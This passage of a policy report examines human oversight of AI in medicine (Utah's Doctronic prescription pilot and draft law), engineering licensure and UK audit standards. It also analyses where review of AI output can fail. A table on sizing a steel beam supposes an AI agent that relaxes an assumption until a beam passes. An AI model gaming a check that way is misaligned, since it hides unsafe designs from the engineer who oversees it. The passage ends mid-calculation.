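About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic analyzed the cases where the AI and the supervising clinicians had disagreed and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the Office thought the safeguards substantially limited the danger to typical users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

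Later figures are less reassuring. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that reviewing doctors agreed with the system in 91% of initial cases and 97% after a second review. Nonalgorithmic, citing data that journalists obtained from the state, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. In 13 of the renewals under review, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI and someone flagged a safety concern, which is roughly 2% if the doctors reviewed about 600 renewals. Doctronic points to 97% agreement and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the figures for the state.

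Agreement between the AI and a doctor is a weak measure of safety if both rely on the same incomplete information. Jaiswal and colleagues note that public documents do not show that the system can see patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes. Yet some drugs on the list, such as the thyroid medicine levothyroxine, require blood tests to be used safely. The chatbot asks whether the patient has had the tests, but many patients will not know what the results mean. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," Jaiswal and colleagues write. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered making access to patients' health records a condition of the pilot, and compared the benefits with the information available in ordinary renewal decisions (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

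An earlier Doctronic study compared the company's AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. Their treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of cases, but their leading diagnoses matched in only 81%. Urgent-care visits usually concern new complaints, so the study is a poor test of whether the AI can judge if someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years.

### The licensing board's call to suspend the pilot

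The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On 20 April it recommended suspending the pilot immediately. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and interactions, and adjust the dose if necessary. Without this review, patients could stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

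The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials said that several medical professionals had examined the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They offered to share data with the board but reminded its members that their role was advisory.

The state had a good answer for the first phase, because a patient gets much the same protection as before if a doctor properly reviews each renewal. The board's argument is stronger for the later phases, when a patient could take the drug before a doctor reads the request, or without any doctor reading it. The dispute also showed that a medical board may have little power here. In Utah, the Office and the licensing division could approve the pilot without consulting the board and continue it despite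 the board's objection.

Tanner reports that as of early November the pilot was still in its first phase, with a practitioner authorising every request. Low volume may be one reason. If 600 completed renewals were spread evenly across nine drug classes, each class would have about 67, far short of 250.

Utah has nevertheless expanded the wider programme. In October it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). Yesil reports that one company in the programme plans to offer first-time prescriptions for acne, which goes beyond renewing a doctor's prescription. Mello had criticised the lack of any plan to evaluate Doctronic independently (Stanford FSI, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*).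 The October expansion included outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

### What Utah's draft law counts as meaningful review

On 24 November the Office and state representative Dave Shallenberger posted draft legislation for Utah's 2027 session. The Office has invited comments and calls the text "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) quotes and summarises the draft's main provisions.

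The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes according to what happens before a clinician decides:

- An *assistive* system may draft a note or suggest a diagnosis, but a licensed provider must make an "affirmative decision" before any clinical action follows.
- A *directive* system follows a written protocol that has been approved, and acts on the patient's care before a provider has reviewed the step.
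- An *integrated autonomous* system makes diagnoses, gives treatment or issues prescriptions "without meaningful review".

Meaningful review requires a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. The provider must also have the authority to change or reject the output.

Suppose a man asks Doctronic for another 90 days of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. He feels well, reports no side effects and says he has had his blood tests. He does not know that the latest one showed high potassium, which lisinopril can make worse. The AI recommends renewal. If a doctor opens his request, sees the potassium result and can stop the prescription before it goes out, that is meaningful review. The draft also lists five practices that do not count. Each could let this renewal through:

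| Practice that does not count | How it could fail this patient |
|---|---|
| Checking a sample of the outputs | Doctors read 5–10% of the month's renewals, and his is not among them. |
| Checking after the output has reached the patient | A doctor notices the potassium result two days after he collects the tablets. |
| Confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete | A doctor sees that he answered every question and approves the renewal. |
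| Letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it | The renewal goes to the pharmacy after ten minutes because nobody objected. |
| Review by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information | A doctor has 200 renewals to clear in an hour, or cannot see his blood tests. |

The pilot's second and third phases fail this definition. The first phase passes only if the reviewing doctors have enough time and information. A doctor who reads every request carefully but sees only the patient's own answers might still fall short. The state told the licensing board in April that the first phase already met the standard of care, and its own draft could make that claim harder to defend. Much would depend on how Utah interprets "too little information", since doctors outside the pilot also renew prescriptions without recent test results.

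A pharmacist's check would probably not be enough either. The draft requires a reviewer who can change or reject a renewal, but the pilot only provides for the pharmacist to refer a doubtful one to a doctor. A pharmacist can, however, measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, which Doctronic's AI cannot do (Drug Topics, 2026).

The line between the two more independent classes is less clear. A directive system also acts without meaningful review, because a review that comes after the drug reaches the patient is not meaningful. The written protocol seems to distinguish it from the other class. This may matter little in practice, because the draft would allow both classes only under a temporary agreement with the state, and no such agreement could waive malpractice liability.

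Utah's draft is more useful to a supervisor than a general demand for human oversight, because it rules out the usual shortcuts. Enforcing it would take good records. In its letter, Public Citizen asks boards to require documentation of when clinicians intervene, override or reject AI outputs. With those records, an inspector could see if a doctor had approved 200 renewals in an hour.

### Who pays when the doctor misses the error

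Under the draft, a clinician who acts on a wrong AI output is presumed to have met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient can rebut this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. In the lisinopril case, a doctor who approved the renewal with the potassium result on the screen would lose the protection, but would probably keep it if the system had not shown the result.

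The draft counters this apparent reason to show doctors less information in two ways. First, a doctor with too little information is not carrying out meaningful review, so the system would no longer qualify as assistive. Second, the presumption does not protect the hospital or the developer, including for how they configured the system. If a system acts before any clinician reviews its output, the draft treats whoever controls it as a health care provider, whom patients can sue for malpractice. The broad definition of a controller may include a hospital that only configures the system.

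Juries would still decide what a reasonable provider would have caught, and the AI's answer may influence them. Nonalgorithmic reports that Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 652 adults a case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. In another experiment, roughly three-quarters of participants found against a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. A doctor therefore has a legal reason to form an opinion before looking at the AI's, although Utah's draft does not require it.

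### Physician oversight and access to care

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main national association of US doctors, adopted new AI policies in June 2026. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) describes their central principle as AI assisting doctors rather than making decisions on its own. The AMA opposes letting autonomous or semi-autonomous AI replace a physician's review when an insurer decides whether to cover treatment. It wants the AI tools that insurers use to review care audited every year and after significant changes to a model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. It also plans to work on standards for tools that advise doctors, so that doctors can understand and evaluate the evidence behind a recommendation.

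AMA policy does not bind boards or legislatures. Doctors also have a financial interest in remaining necessary. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), an advocacy group's model bill to regulate AI as a provider of care, dismisses some restrictions as "professional turf wars". Doctors' financial interest does not make the safety concern wrong, but it is a good reason to ask what happens to patients who cannot easily see a doctor.

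In its proposal to the state, Doctronic argues for better access to care. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and some rural counties have no primary care provider. People whose prescriptions run out may stop taking their medicine. The proposal cites estimates that not taking medicines as prescribed costs the United States $100 billion to $300 billion a year in direct health spending. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Gerke and colleagues (2026) accept that AI renewals could help people with chronic diseases keep taking their medicines but warn of risks with some of the drugs, according to the Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*.

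Much of the dispute is about what the AI replaces. The licensing board compares it with a doctor who reassesses the patient. Its chair, Alan Smith, has said that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their condition or history has changed. Doctronic compares it with current practice, saying that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both kinds of renewal happen, and a patient who would otherwise run out of medicine has the most to gain. Utah has not yet published how many of the pilot's patients fall into each group, and without those figures nobody can say whether the service improves health overall.

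At its present size, the pilot could meet the draft's definition of meaningful review without seriously limiting access. It received 2,317 requests in nine months, or between eight and nine a day. At five minutes each, one doctor could review a day's requests in about 45 minutes. Patients would still save a journey and could still apply at midnight, though approval might have to wait until morning. If the service grew to 100,000 requests a month, the same review would take more than 8,300 hours a month, the work of about 50 full-time doctors, and the requirement would then seriously limit access.

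### What a supervising doctor must know about the model

The rules for doctors are much vaguer about knowledge than about accountability. The Federation's 2024 policy recommends education on AI, and the Federation's workgroup has not yet reported on practitioners' qualifications. Under Doctronic's agreement, its doctors are to be "specifically trained in the program", but the agreement does not describe the training. California's bar, by comparison, specifies what lawyers should understand about a system before they use it.

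The State of Utah's *AI in Clinical Medicine*, an undated set of slides, says there is "no framework for competency, scope, or oversight" for clinical AI. It describes a state working group that will review evidence on these subjects and advise the licensing board.

The lisinopril case suggests that such a framework should require a reviewing doctor to know whether the system had the potassium result or only asked the patient about it, because this changes what a recommendation to renew means. The doctor should also know which findings make the system refer a case and for which drugs reviewers have most often overruled it. Medical training doesn't cover any of this, and a doctor can't work it out from a single recommendation.

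Some of that information may soon be harder to get. Nonalgorithmic reports that from 28 December 2026, a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs. Utah's draft would require hospitals to obtain this information before they deploy a tool. Hospitals would also have to record which version is running, which patients it is for, who may act on its output, and when a clinician must review or overrule it.

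## What engineering licensure asks of engineers

To seal a design, an engineer must have been in responsible charge of it, which means having directly controlled and personally supervised the work. Engineers therefore have to account for how a design was made, and one who only checks an AI system's output may break the rules even if the design is sound. Lawyers and doctors meet most of their regulators' requirements if they properly check the output before anyone relies on it.

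### The seal and responsible charge

Each US state licenses its own engineers through a state board. The boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose *Model Law* (2023) is a template for state legislation and has no force until a state adopts it. An engineer's seal is a stamp or digital image that identifies the licence holder, and public authorities commonly refuse building plans that lack one.

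*Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a voluntary body, says this test of direct control and personal supervision comes from the model law. Under the NSPE's strict interpretation, the engineer must be active in the work "from conception to completion", and reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them is not enough.

State definitions vary, but several also cover how the work is done. The Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists "establishing the manner or method" of the work as evidence of responsible charge, along with reviewing and correcting it. The California Business and Professions Code requires "independent control and direction" of the design. In North Carolina, an engineer must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers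 and Surveyors (2024) notes that an update to this rule removed the word "employee", so the wording no longer implies that someone on the payroll did the work.

These rules make it harder for engineers to sell their seals to people who draw up plans without a licence. They also reflect a limit of reviewing only finished work. A drawing shows which foundation the designer chose, but not whether the designer read the soil report. However, at least one state lets an engineer seal work by another licensed engineer or architect after a thorough review. That exception depends on the other person's licence, so it would not cover a design by an AI agent.

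The seal also limits what an agent may do. The model rules, parts of which appear in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), require a digital signature to be under the sole control of the person using it and to become invalid if anyone changes the document. An engineer who gave an agent the signing credentials would therefore break the first requirement, and an agent that corrected one dimension on a sealed drawing would void the signature.

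### The NSPE's case on AI-drafted work

The NSPE's ethics board applied responsible charge to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2). Engineer A, an environmental engineer, has to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to check Engineer A's reports has retired. Engineer A uses AI for both jobs, including a new drafting tool that Engineer A has never tried.

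Engineer A checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gives the design only a cursory review. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and omit safety features required by local regulations.

The ethics board accepted that the report had remained under Engineer A's direction and control, but faulted Engineer A for putting the client's confidential information into an open AI tool without permission and for not citing technical sources. On the design, the board decided that using AI was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge before sealing the documents.

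The board compared AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge its recommendations and understand the results before accepting them. Engineer A did none of this for the design.

The two halves of the decision are hard to reconcile with the NSPE's definition. Engineer A mostly reviewed the report after the AI had drafted it, and the board approved, possibly because Engineer A had monitored the site for over a year and so knew the subject independently. But the board did not decide whether an equally thorough review would have made the design acceptable. Under the NSPE's definition, it would not have, unless the engineer had also helped develop the design.

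### Which AI texts are binding

State definitions of responsible charge bind engineers whatever tools they use. The NSPE's ethics opinions are not law, though a state board could reach the same result under its own rules. Most texts written specifically about AI are advisory.

NCEES adopted a position statement on AI in August 2025, according to its newsletter, *Licensure Exchange* (2025). Under the statement, engineers must not use AI to practise outside their competence, and must check its outputs independently before using them. NCEES also urges state boards to write their own guidelines or rules. Idaho's board had noticed more engineers using AI to generate plans and technical analyses. In January 2026 it sent the statement to licensees with a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), explaining that Idaho had not adopted the statement into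 law or rule.

Two state boards have interpreted their existing rules differently. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software. Engineers should review its outputs for completeness and accuracy, and the board saw no need for new rules. The North Carolina board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) call for engineers to control all data inputs, supervise work in progress and keep detailed records. Engineers must also be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.

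North Carolina's reproduction test gives engineers a clear reason to keep their skills. But it would also stop them from using an agent for any design they could not produce themselves, even if they could easily confirm that the design was safe.

The most detailed text comes from Canada. Professional Engineers and Geoscientists Newfoundland and Labrador (PEGNL), the provincial regulator, approved its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) in May. It is a guideline under the province's legislation, but PEGNL warns that engineers who don't follow it could face discipline. Engineers must record which AI tools and versions they used and how they checked the results. They must also tell clients when AI materially influences a deliverable. The NSPE's ethics board, by contrast, found no general duty to disclose AI use unless the contract requires it.

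PEGNL's examples of proper use include using AI to optimise a structural design that an engineer has produced manually, then checking the result by hand against codes and practice standards. Another is using AI to predict ground risks, with documented validation and an engineer's interpretation. Improper uses include relying solely on AI for earthquake analysis, submitting unverified AI drawings as final, and letting unqualified people run AI tools in place of professional oversight. None of these examples covers an engineer carefully verifying a first design produced by an agent, which is probably the case engineers will ask about most.

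In the June 2026 issue of NCEES's *Licensure Exchange*, Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, proposed a framework for investigating complaints. Under it, investigators would ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and with appropriate oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output. Cornett recommends using AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling before using it on anything an engineer will seal. The framework is Cornett's opinion rather than NCEES policy. It is harder to apply to agents, because an agent the engineer has chosen may then choose other tools itself.

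NCEES's members had 96 motions to consider at their August 2026 meeting. None of the motions listed in NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) is explicitly about AI. Two concern seals and signatures, but a committee drafted them in response to fraud, including fake seals on work sold through freelance websites. Another committee recommended not changing the model rule on seals until boards had settled on better security measures.

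### What carries over from older design software

Engineers have faced a similar question about earlier software. In a case from about 1990, the NSPE's ethics board allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-aided drafting and design. In 1998 it considered the case of an engineer who had bought a CD-ROM advertised as letting anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking. The engineer had no experience in that kind of work, and the board found it unethical to offer such services by relying on the disc.

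Structural analysis programs became trustworthy partly because engineers could test them. The engineer describes a structure's shape, supports and loads, and chooses a type of analysis. The program then solves a fixed set of equations, and the same inputs give the same answer each time. An AI agent may choose the type of analysis itself, and may choose differently the next day, so some of the usual checks no longer work.

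Tests against known answers are weaker evidence for an AI agent than for conventional software. A beam resting on two supports under an even load has an exact textbook solution, and if a program matches it, the test shows that the program's method works for beams of that kind. If an agent gets the same beam right, the test shows only that it chose and applied a suitable method that time. The engineer needs many such tests to estimate how often the agent fails, much as a lawyer would with contract summaries. PEGNL still expects engineers to test AI tools on problems with known answers, but it accepts that full verification may be impractical for tools based on large language models and asks for closer professional oversight to compensate.

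Changing an input is also less informative with an agent. In a simple elastic analysis, doubling the load should double how far a beam bends. If the agent's answer does not double, the agent may have made an error or switched to another method. To interpret the result, the engineer must find out which method it used each time. Because the method can change between runs, a manual listing the program's assumptions is no longer enough, and the engineer needs a record of the assumptions made in each run.

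A hand calculation remains more useful than other checks when an AI agent does the design, because the forces in a beam do not depend on who or what chose the beam. The calculation must start from independent information, because an engineer who copies the loads from the agent's report will repeat any mistake in them.

Engineers can recover much of what they lose if they have the agent do the calculations in a conventional, tested program. The program's existing tests then cover the arithmetic, and the engineer can concentrate on the inputs and the choice of method.

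### Sizing a steel beam

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to choose a steel beam for an office floor. The beam spans 30 feet between simple supports and is one of several parallel beams spaced 10 feet apart. The floor weighs 60 pounds per square foot, including the steel, and the engineer allows another 50 for people and furniture. Each foot of beam therefore carries 600 pounds of permanent load and 500 pounds of variable load.

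US practice multiplies these loads by 1.2 and 1.6 to provide a safety margin, giving 1,520 pounds per foot. The greatest bending moment, a measure of how hard the load bends the beam, is the load per foot times the span squared, divided by eight:

1,520 × 30² ÷ 8 = 171,000 foot-pounds

The agent proposes a W14×30, a standard section about 14 inches deep that weighs 30 pounds per foot. In ordinary structural steel it can resist about 177,000 foot-pounds, so it is strong enough. But it would sag about 1.08 inches under the variable load, and a common limit of 1/360 of the span allows only 1 inch. A W16×31 weighs only one pound more per foot, resists about 203,000 foot-pounds and sags about 0.84 inches. If the engineer had asked only for the lightest beam that was strong enough, the W14×30 would have been a correct answer even though it sags too much.

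The W16×31 has a less visible weakness. Its strength of 203,000 foot-pounds depends on the floor holding the top of the beam in place along its length. If the beam is neither fastened to the floor nor braced between its ends, it can twist sideways, and its strength falls below 40,000 foot-pounds. A hand calculation based on the same assumption will confirm the agent's answer, so the engineer has to look at how the floor connects to the beam.

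The engineer's work on this beam might be divided as follows:

| Stage | What the engineer does | Error this could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | Sets the span, the supports and the use of the room | The agent assumes office loads for a room full of filing cabinets |
| Beforehand | Sets the building code, the sag limit and the permitted analysis program | The agent checks strength but not sag |
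| During the work | Approves the loads, supports and bracing before the agent picks a size | The agent assumes that the floor braces the beam |
| During the work | Reads the record of failed attempts and changes of method | The agent relaxes an assumption until a beam passes |
| Before sealing | Recalculates the bending moment, strength and sag from the original drawings | The agent used the wrong span or made an arithmetic error |
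| Before sealing | Compares the final drawing with the calculation | The drawing still shows the W14×30 |

In the first four rows, responsible charge requires more than reviewing the output. Under Oregon's definition, an engineer who lets the agent choose the method has a weak claim to have established it. A control point before the agent picks a size would let the engineer approve the method while it is still easy to change.

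For one beam, all this may take longer than doing the job by hand, but it saves time on a whole building. If the agent sizes 400 beams and each hand check takes 15 minutes, checking them all would take 100 hours. With a conventional program, an engineer might recalculate only the most heavily loaded and unusual beams, because the program applies the same method to the rest. An agent, however, may treat two similar beams differently. To justify checking only a selection, the engineer should make the agent run all 400 beams through one tested program with fixed settings, and separately check every beam where the agent departed from that procedure.

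It is less clear whether regulators would accept this. PEGNL requires engineers to verify AI-generated designs and calculations independently, which could mean checking all 400, but it lets them use "traditional methods or professional judgment". North Carolina requires engineers to be able to reproduce an output, which is easier than recalculating every beam.

### Liability and the standard of care

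Responsible charge is a licensing test and does not determine who pays for a failure. California's definition expressly excludes financial liability, but the one in the Alabama Administrative Code includes legal responsibility for the work. Compensation claims usually depend on whether the engineer met the standard of care.

*Leading Through AI Risk* (August 2026), from the research institute of the American Council of Engineering Companies, draws on interviews with 21 people from engineering firms, public clients, technology companies, AI consultancies, insurance and law, and licensing bodies. They broadly agreed that engineers and their firms remain responsible for work done with AI. Legal and insurance specialists said that a firm becomes liable when it fails to take reasonable care, for example by letting an AI error influence a design without proper review.

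That may reassure firms more than it should. Several participants saw AI as no different from any other engineering tool, but the ACEC Research Institute also notes that generative AI, unlike conventional engineering software, gives probabilistic outputs. A firm that reviewed an agent's work only as closely as it reviews the output of a tested analysis program could fall short of reasonable care. The institute chose its participants for their experience and does not present their agreement as representative of the profession.

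One client, a public infrastructure owner, did not mind whether engineers used AI and said, "I care whether the answer is right." Licensing officials, however, expected engineers to stay meaningfully involved throughout and to know enough to evaluate the AI's analysis independently. A firm could therefore satisfy its client with a sound bridge and still have a licensing problem if its engineers did not meet those expectations.

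Participants generally advised firms to record the reasons for engineering decisions rather than every exchange with an AI tool. For the steel beam, it would be useful to record why the engineer accepted that the floor braced it. A full log would still help if the agent had tried several methods, since the engineer might not know in advance which step mattered.

The institute also expects that, as AI becomes more common, lawyers may ask why a firm did not use an AI-assisted check. If most competent firms used a check that reliably flagged unbraced beams, a firm that relied on a tired engineer and missed one could struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

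## What auditing standards ask of auditors

Auditing divides competence between the auditor and the firm. An engineer who seals a design must have controlled it personally, but the partner who signs an audit opinion may lead dozens of people in several countries and cannot have done most of the work. The firm therefore supplies part of the competence by choosing and testing the methods and software, and by training staff to use them. The partner's team must apply them properly to the audited company's accounts. AI agents fit this arrangement fairly easily because large audit firms already approved software centrally before they used agents.

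### The firm's share and the auditor's share

An audit gives investors reasonable assurance, though not a guarantee, that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to affect investors' decisions. In the UK, ISQM (UK) 1, a binding standard on quality management, requires audit firms to obtain or develop suitable technology, maintain it and use it appropriately. Firms meet this duty largely through certification, a process for testing and approving a tool before audit teams rely on it.

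The audit team is responsible for the data it enters into the tool and for how it uses the results. In the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) of certification at the six largest UK firms, all six said that each team must assess whether the data it enters is complete and accurate. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) requires the file for each audit to document the use of an AI tool, but allows the firm to keep much of the information about the tool's development centrally.

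An auditor can therefore rely on a certified tool without having read its test results. This is reasonable, since few accountants could evaluate a language model themselves. But a mistake by the central team affects every audit that uses the tool.

The FRC wrote its March 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI mainly for these central teams. The guidance is advisory, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft says it explains how existing standards apply to AI without creating new ones.

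### Three ways an AI tool can damage an audit

The FRC calls the most familiar risk "deficient output", where the tool gets something wrong. A language model may invent, omit or distort information, reason badly, or contradict itself. The instructions can also be at fault. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to assess a company's internal controls one by one and then combine the results. If several controls depend on the same employee, the overall assessment will be too favourable because the auditor did not ask the tool to look for shared weaknesses.

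An auditor misuses a tool's output by drawing the wrong conclusion from a correct result. Suppose a tool searches a set of contracts for leases and summarises the ones it finds. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of all the contracts may miss an obligation that the company should have set money aside for.

The remaining risk is a non-compliant method, where the firm's own procedures let teams rely on a tool in ways that auditing standards do not allow. Auditors traditionally test a sample of transactions. AI can examine all of them but may provide weaker evidence about each one, so a firm that treats full coverage as proof of quality could overstate what it has learned. The FRC accepts that it may be impossible to compare the evidence from the two approaches numerically.

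Checking the output line by line protects only against deficient output. The accuracy of the lease summary does not show that the method was compliant, because a non-compliant method can also produce accurate results.

### Four kinds of safeguard

The FRC groups safeguards against deficient output into design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight. It lets firms decide how much to rely on each.

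Good design makes errors less likely or easier to catch. A firm can split a long task into steps, have a second model criticise the first one's work, and pass arithmetic to a calculator. Fixed rules can reject an answer that cites no source or falls outside a plausible range. The firm can also set the order of the steps itself, which usually reduces risk but makes the agent less flexible.

Education and governance determine when and how staff may use a tool. Some firms may require staff to choose from a library of tested prompts. The FRC suggests stricter rules where reviewers may not reliably spot errors. This is sensible because earlier safeguards matter more when the final check is weak.

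### Certifying a tool for one use

The FRC treats certification as approval of a tool for a particular use. A firm that uses the same language model to summarise board minutes and to pick out risky contracts would need to certify it for each use, though some tests could count towards both. The firm decides how broadly to define a use. A broader definition means fewer certifications but more testing for each.

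Certification normally covers a tool's inputs, internal logic and outputs. A firm can rarely inspect a language model's training data and cannot evaluate in advance every prompt its auditors will write, so testing the outputs matters more than it does for many older tools. The FRC suggests testing ordinary, unusual and diverse cases, as well as any known weaknesses. Firms may also want to run their own tests even if the vendor supplies outside assurance.

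Before fully certifying a tool, a firm may release it to a few audit teams, which often also carry out the full conventional procedure. Doing both costs more than using either method alone, but it is one of the few chances to compare them on real clients.

The FRC lists several reasons to recertify a tool, including a change that materially alters its performance, a materially different use, observed problems, revised standards and the passage of time. In 2024, most of the six largest firms told the FRC, for its thematic review, that they recertified a tool only after a change and relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice one. Two firms made that person confirm each year whether anything significant had changed. One firm recertified every tool at least every three years.

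Relying on that person works well for software the firm updates itself, but less well for a model hosted by a vendor, who may change it without anyone at the firm knowing. The FRC advises firms to monitor updates and control whether they reach audit tools. Rerunning a fixed set of test cases every week would also reveal some unannounced changes.

All this assumes that a firm has technical specialists. In *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), an article from ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, Ian Pay points out that smaller firms lack these specialists and depend heavily on outside providers. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, adds that most AI tools now used in audit are features of existing products, and says he would have liked more advice on what to ask vendors. So a small firm may have to rely on the vendor for much of the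 competence that a large firm supplies itself.

### Control points and suitable reviewers

Certification can also show where to put an agent's control points. If tests show that an agent usually extracts the right clauses from a contract but often misjudges what they mean, the control point belongs after the agent interprets them. Stopping the agent early also saves work, because a team that finds an error at step 3 of 20 does not have to redo the 17 later steps.

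The FRC does not set a grade or qualification for reviewers. They must be competent to identify potential deficiencies in the output, and the expertise this requires depends on how the tool is used. General audit and accounting expertise may be enough for some tools, while others need a specialist. Knowing the client also helps. For example, reviewing an AI-generated estimate of an insurer's future claims might need an actuary as well as someone who knows that the insurer has just entered a new market.

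Reviewers should also know the tool's purpose and known faults, and understand automation bias. According to ICAEW, Clark was disappointed to find automation bias "buried in just a single paragraph". It actually comes up in several places, but the criticism is still fair because the FRC suggests that firms train staff in strategies for avoiding the bias without describing any.

### Summarising a year of board minutes

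The FRC works through two hypothetical tools in detail. The simpler one summarises a company's board minutes, which auditors read to learn about the business and identify risks.

Suppose a manufacturer's board hears in March that a customer has complained about faulty parts. In July it learns that the customer has stopped paying, and in October that lawyers are discussing a settlement. Each item might look minor in a long set of minutes, but together they suggest that the company may owe compensation and may never collect some of the money its accounts show as owed to it.

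The tool first divides the minutes into passages and gives each a permanent identifier. A language model then summarises each meeting separately. A second prompt has the model look for themes across all the meetings, and at this stage it might connect the complaint, the unpaid bills and the settlement. A final step combines the results. Every statement in the summary must cite a passage, which makes the model less likely to invent something and lets the auditor open the source.

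Specialists write the prompts in advance, instructing the model to include any matter whose relevance is unclear and to add nothing that is not in the minutes. An auditor who wants to change a prompt can consult the central technical team. The firm chooses a model that can process the whole year's minutes at once, and allows output long enough to avoid oversimplification.

To certify the tool, the firm tests it on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, and improves the prompts where early results are poor. It does not require perfect accuracy. In training, the firm then warns staff about the errors found in testing and the tool's tendency to sound fluent even when it is wrong.

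The auditor must still read the minutes, and must study the cited passages more closely wherever the summary conflicts with what the auditor knows or affects the risk assessment. The firm suggests giving this job to someone who understands the company. In the manufacturer's case, that person might know that the customer accounts for a fifth of sales. The audit file records that the team used the tool and how the summary affected the team's work.

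The firm also considers the risk that auditors might mistake the summary for a complete account of the company's year. Boards do not discuss everything, so the training explains what the summary covers. The remaining risk, that the method is non-compliant, is low because the firm keeps all its other procedures for assessing risk.

The tool may save little time, since someone still reads every page. Its main benefit is to direct attention and connect items that a tired reader would miss. The hypothetical firm considers building a more complex system that might make reading the minutes unnecessary, but doubts that current models would be consistent enough. The FRC does not specify whether the auditor should read the minutes or the summary first. An auditor who starts with the summary may look mainly for the items it mentions and miss others.

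### When good test results justify less review

The FRC allows lighter review of a well-tested tool, but it gives test results less weight if staff can write their own prompts, because the firm has not tested those prompts.

The FRC's second example applies this reasoning to contracts. Auditors often check revenue by testing a sample of a company's contracts, and a tool helps them choose which ones. It reads every contract and records simple warning signs, such as refunds, bonuses and unusually long terms. It also answers harder questions, such as whether the company has promised one service or several separate ones. A calculator turns the answers into a risk score, and the auditors test every contract that scores above a set threshold.

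The auditors only consider whether the overall result fits their understanding of the company, and don't have to check each score. The FRC argues that the tool's performance in testing is therefore "a good proxy" for its performance in use, since the tool works largely alone in both cases. That is correct if the client's contracts resemble the ones in the test.

This lighter review is much better at exposing scores that are too high than scores that are too low. An auditor who tests a harmless contract with a high score finds nothing wrong and loses an hour, but nobody may ever open a risky contract with a low score. For example, if the tool does not treat a "volume rebate" like a refund, even though both return money to the customer, contracts with rebates will tend to get low scores and the auditors will mostly test contracts without them.

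The FRC expects auditors testing the high-scoring contracts to stay alert for signs that the low-scoring ones are riskier than expected. This is a weak safeguard, because the high-scoring contracts may contain no trace of the problem. Reading a random sample of low-scoring contracts would check for it more directly, but the example does not include this step. Other audit work on revenue might still reveal the rebates.

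The tool's control points have a similar weakness. The tool refers a clause to a person when it has low confidence in how to extract or evaluate it. A tool that failed to connect rebates with refunds would register no uncertainty, so it would not refer the clause. Certification includes deliberately ambiguous contracts to test whether the tool refers them to a person, but this covers only the ambiguities that the testers thought of.

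Good test results justify less review of the kinds of error the tests covered, but they are a poor reason to stop reviewing what the tool has set aside.

### Accepting more faulty outputs for a better audit

The FRC also says that a firm may tolerate a higher chance of faulty output from an AI procedure if the procedure would reduce audit risk much more than the alternatives when its output is sound, provided that the expected audit risk is still lower. Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves accounts containing a material misstatement. In simplified form, it is the chance that the accounts contain one multiplied by the chance that the auditor misses it.

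Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's revenue is materially misstated, and that testing a conventional sample would miss 30% of such misstatements. The audit risk is:

0.20 × 0.30 = 6%

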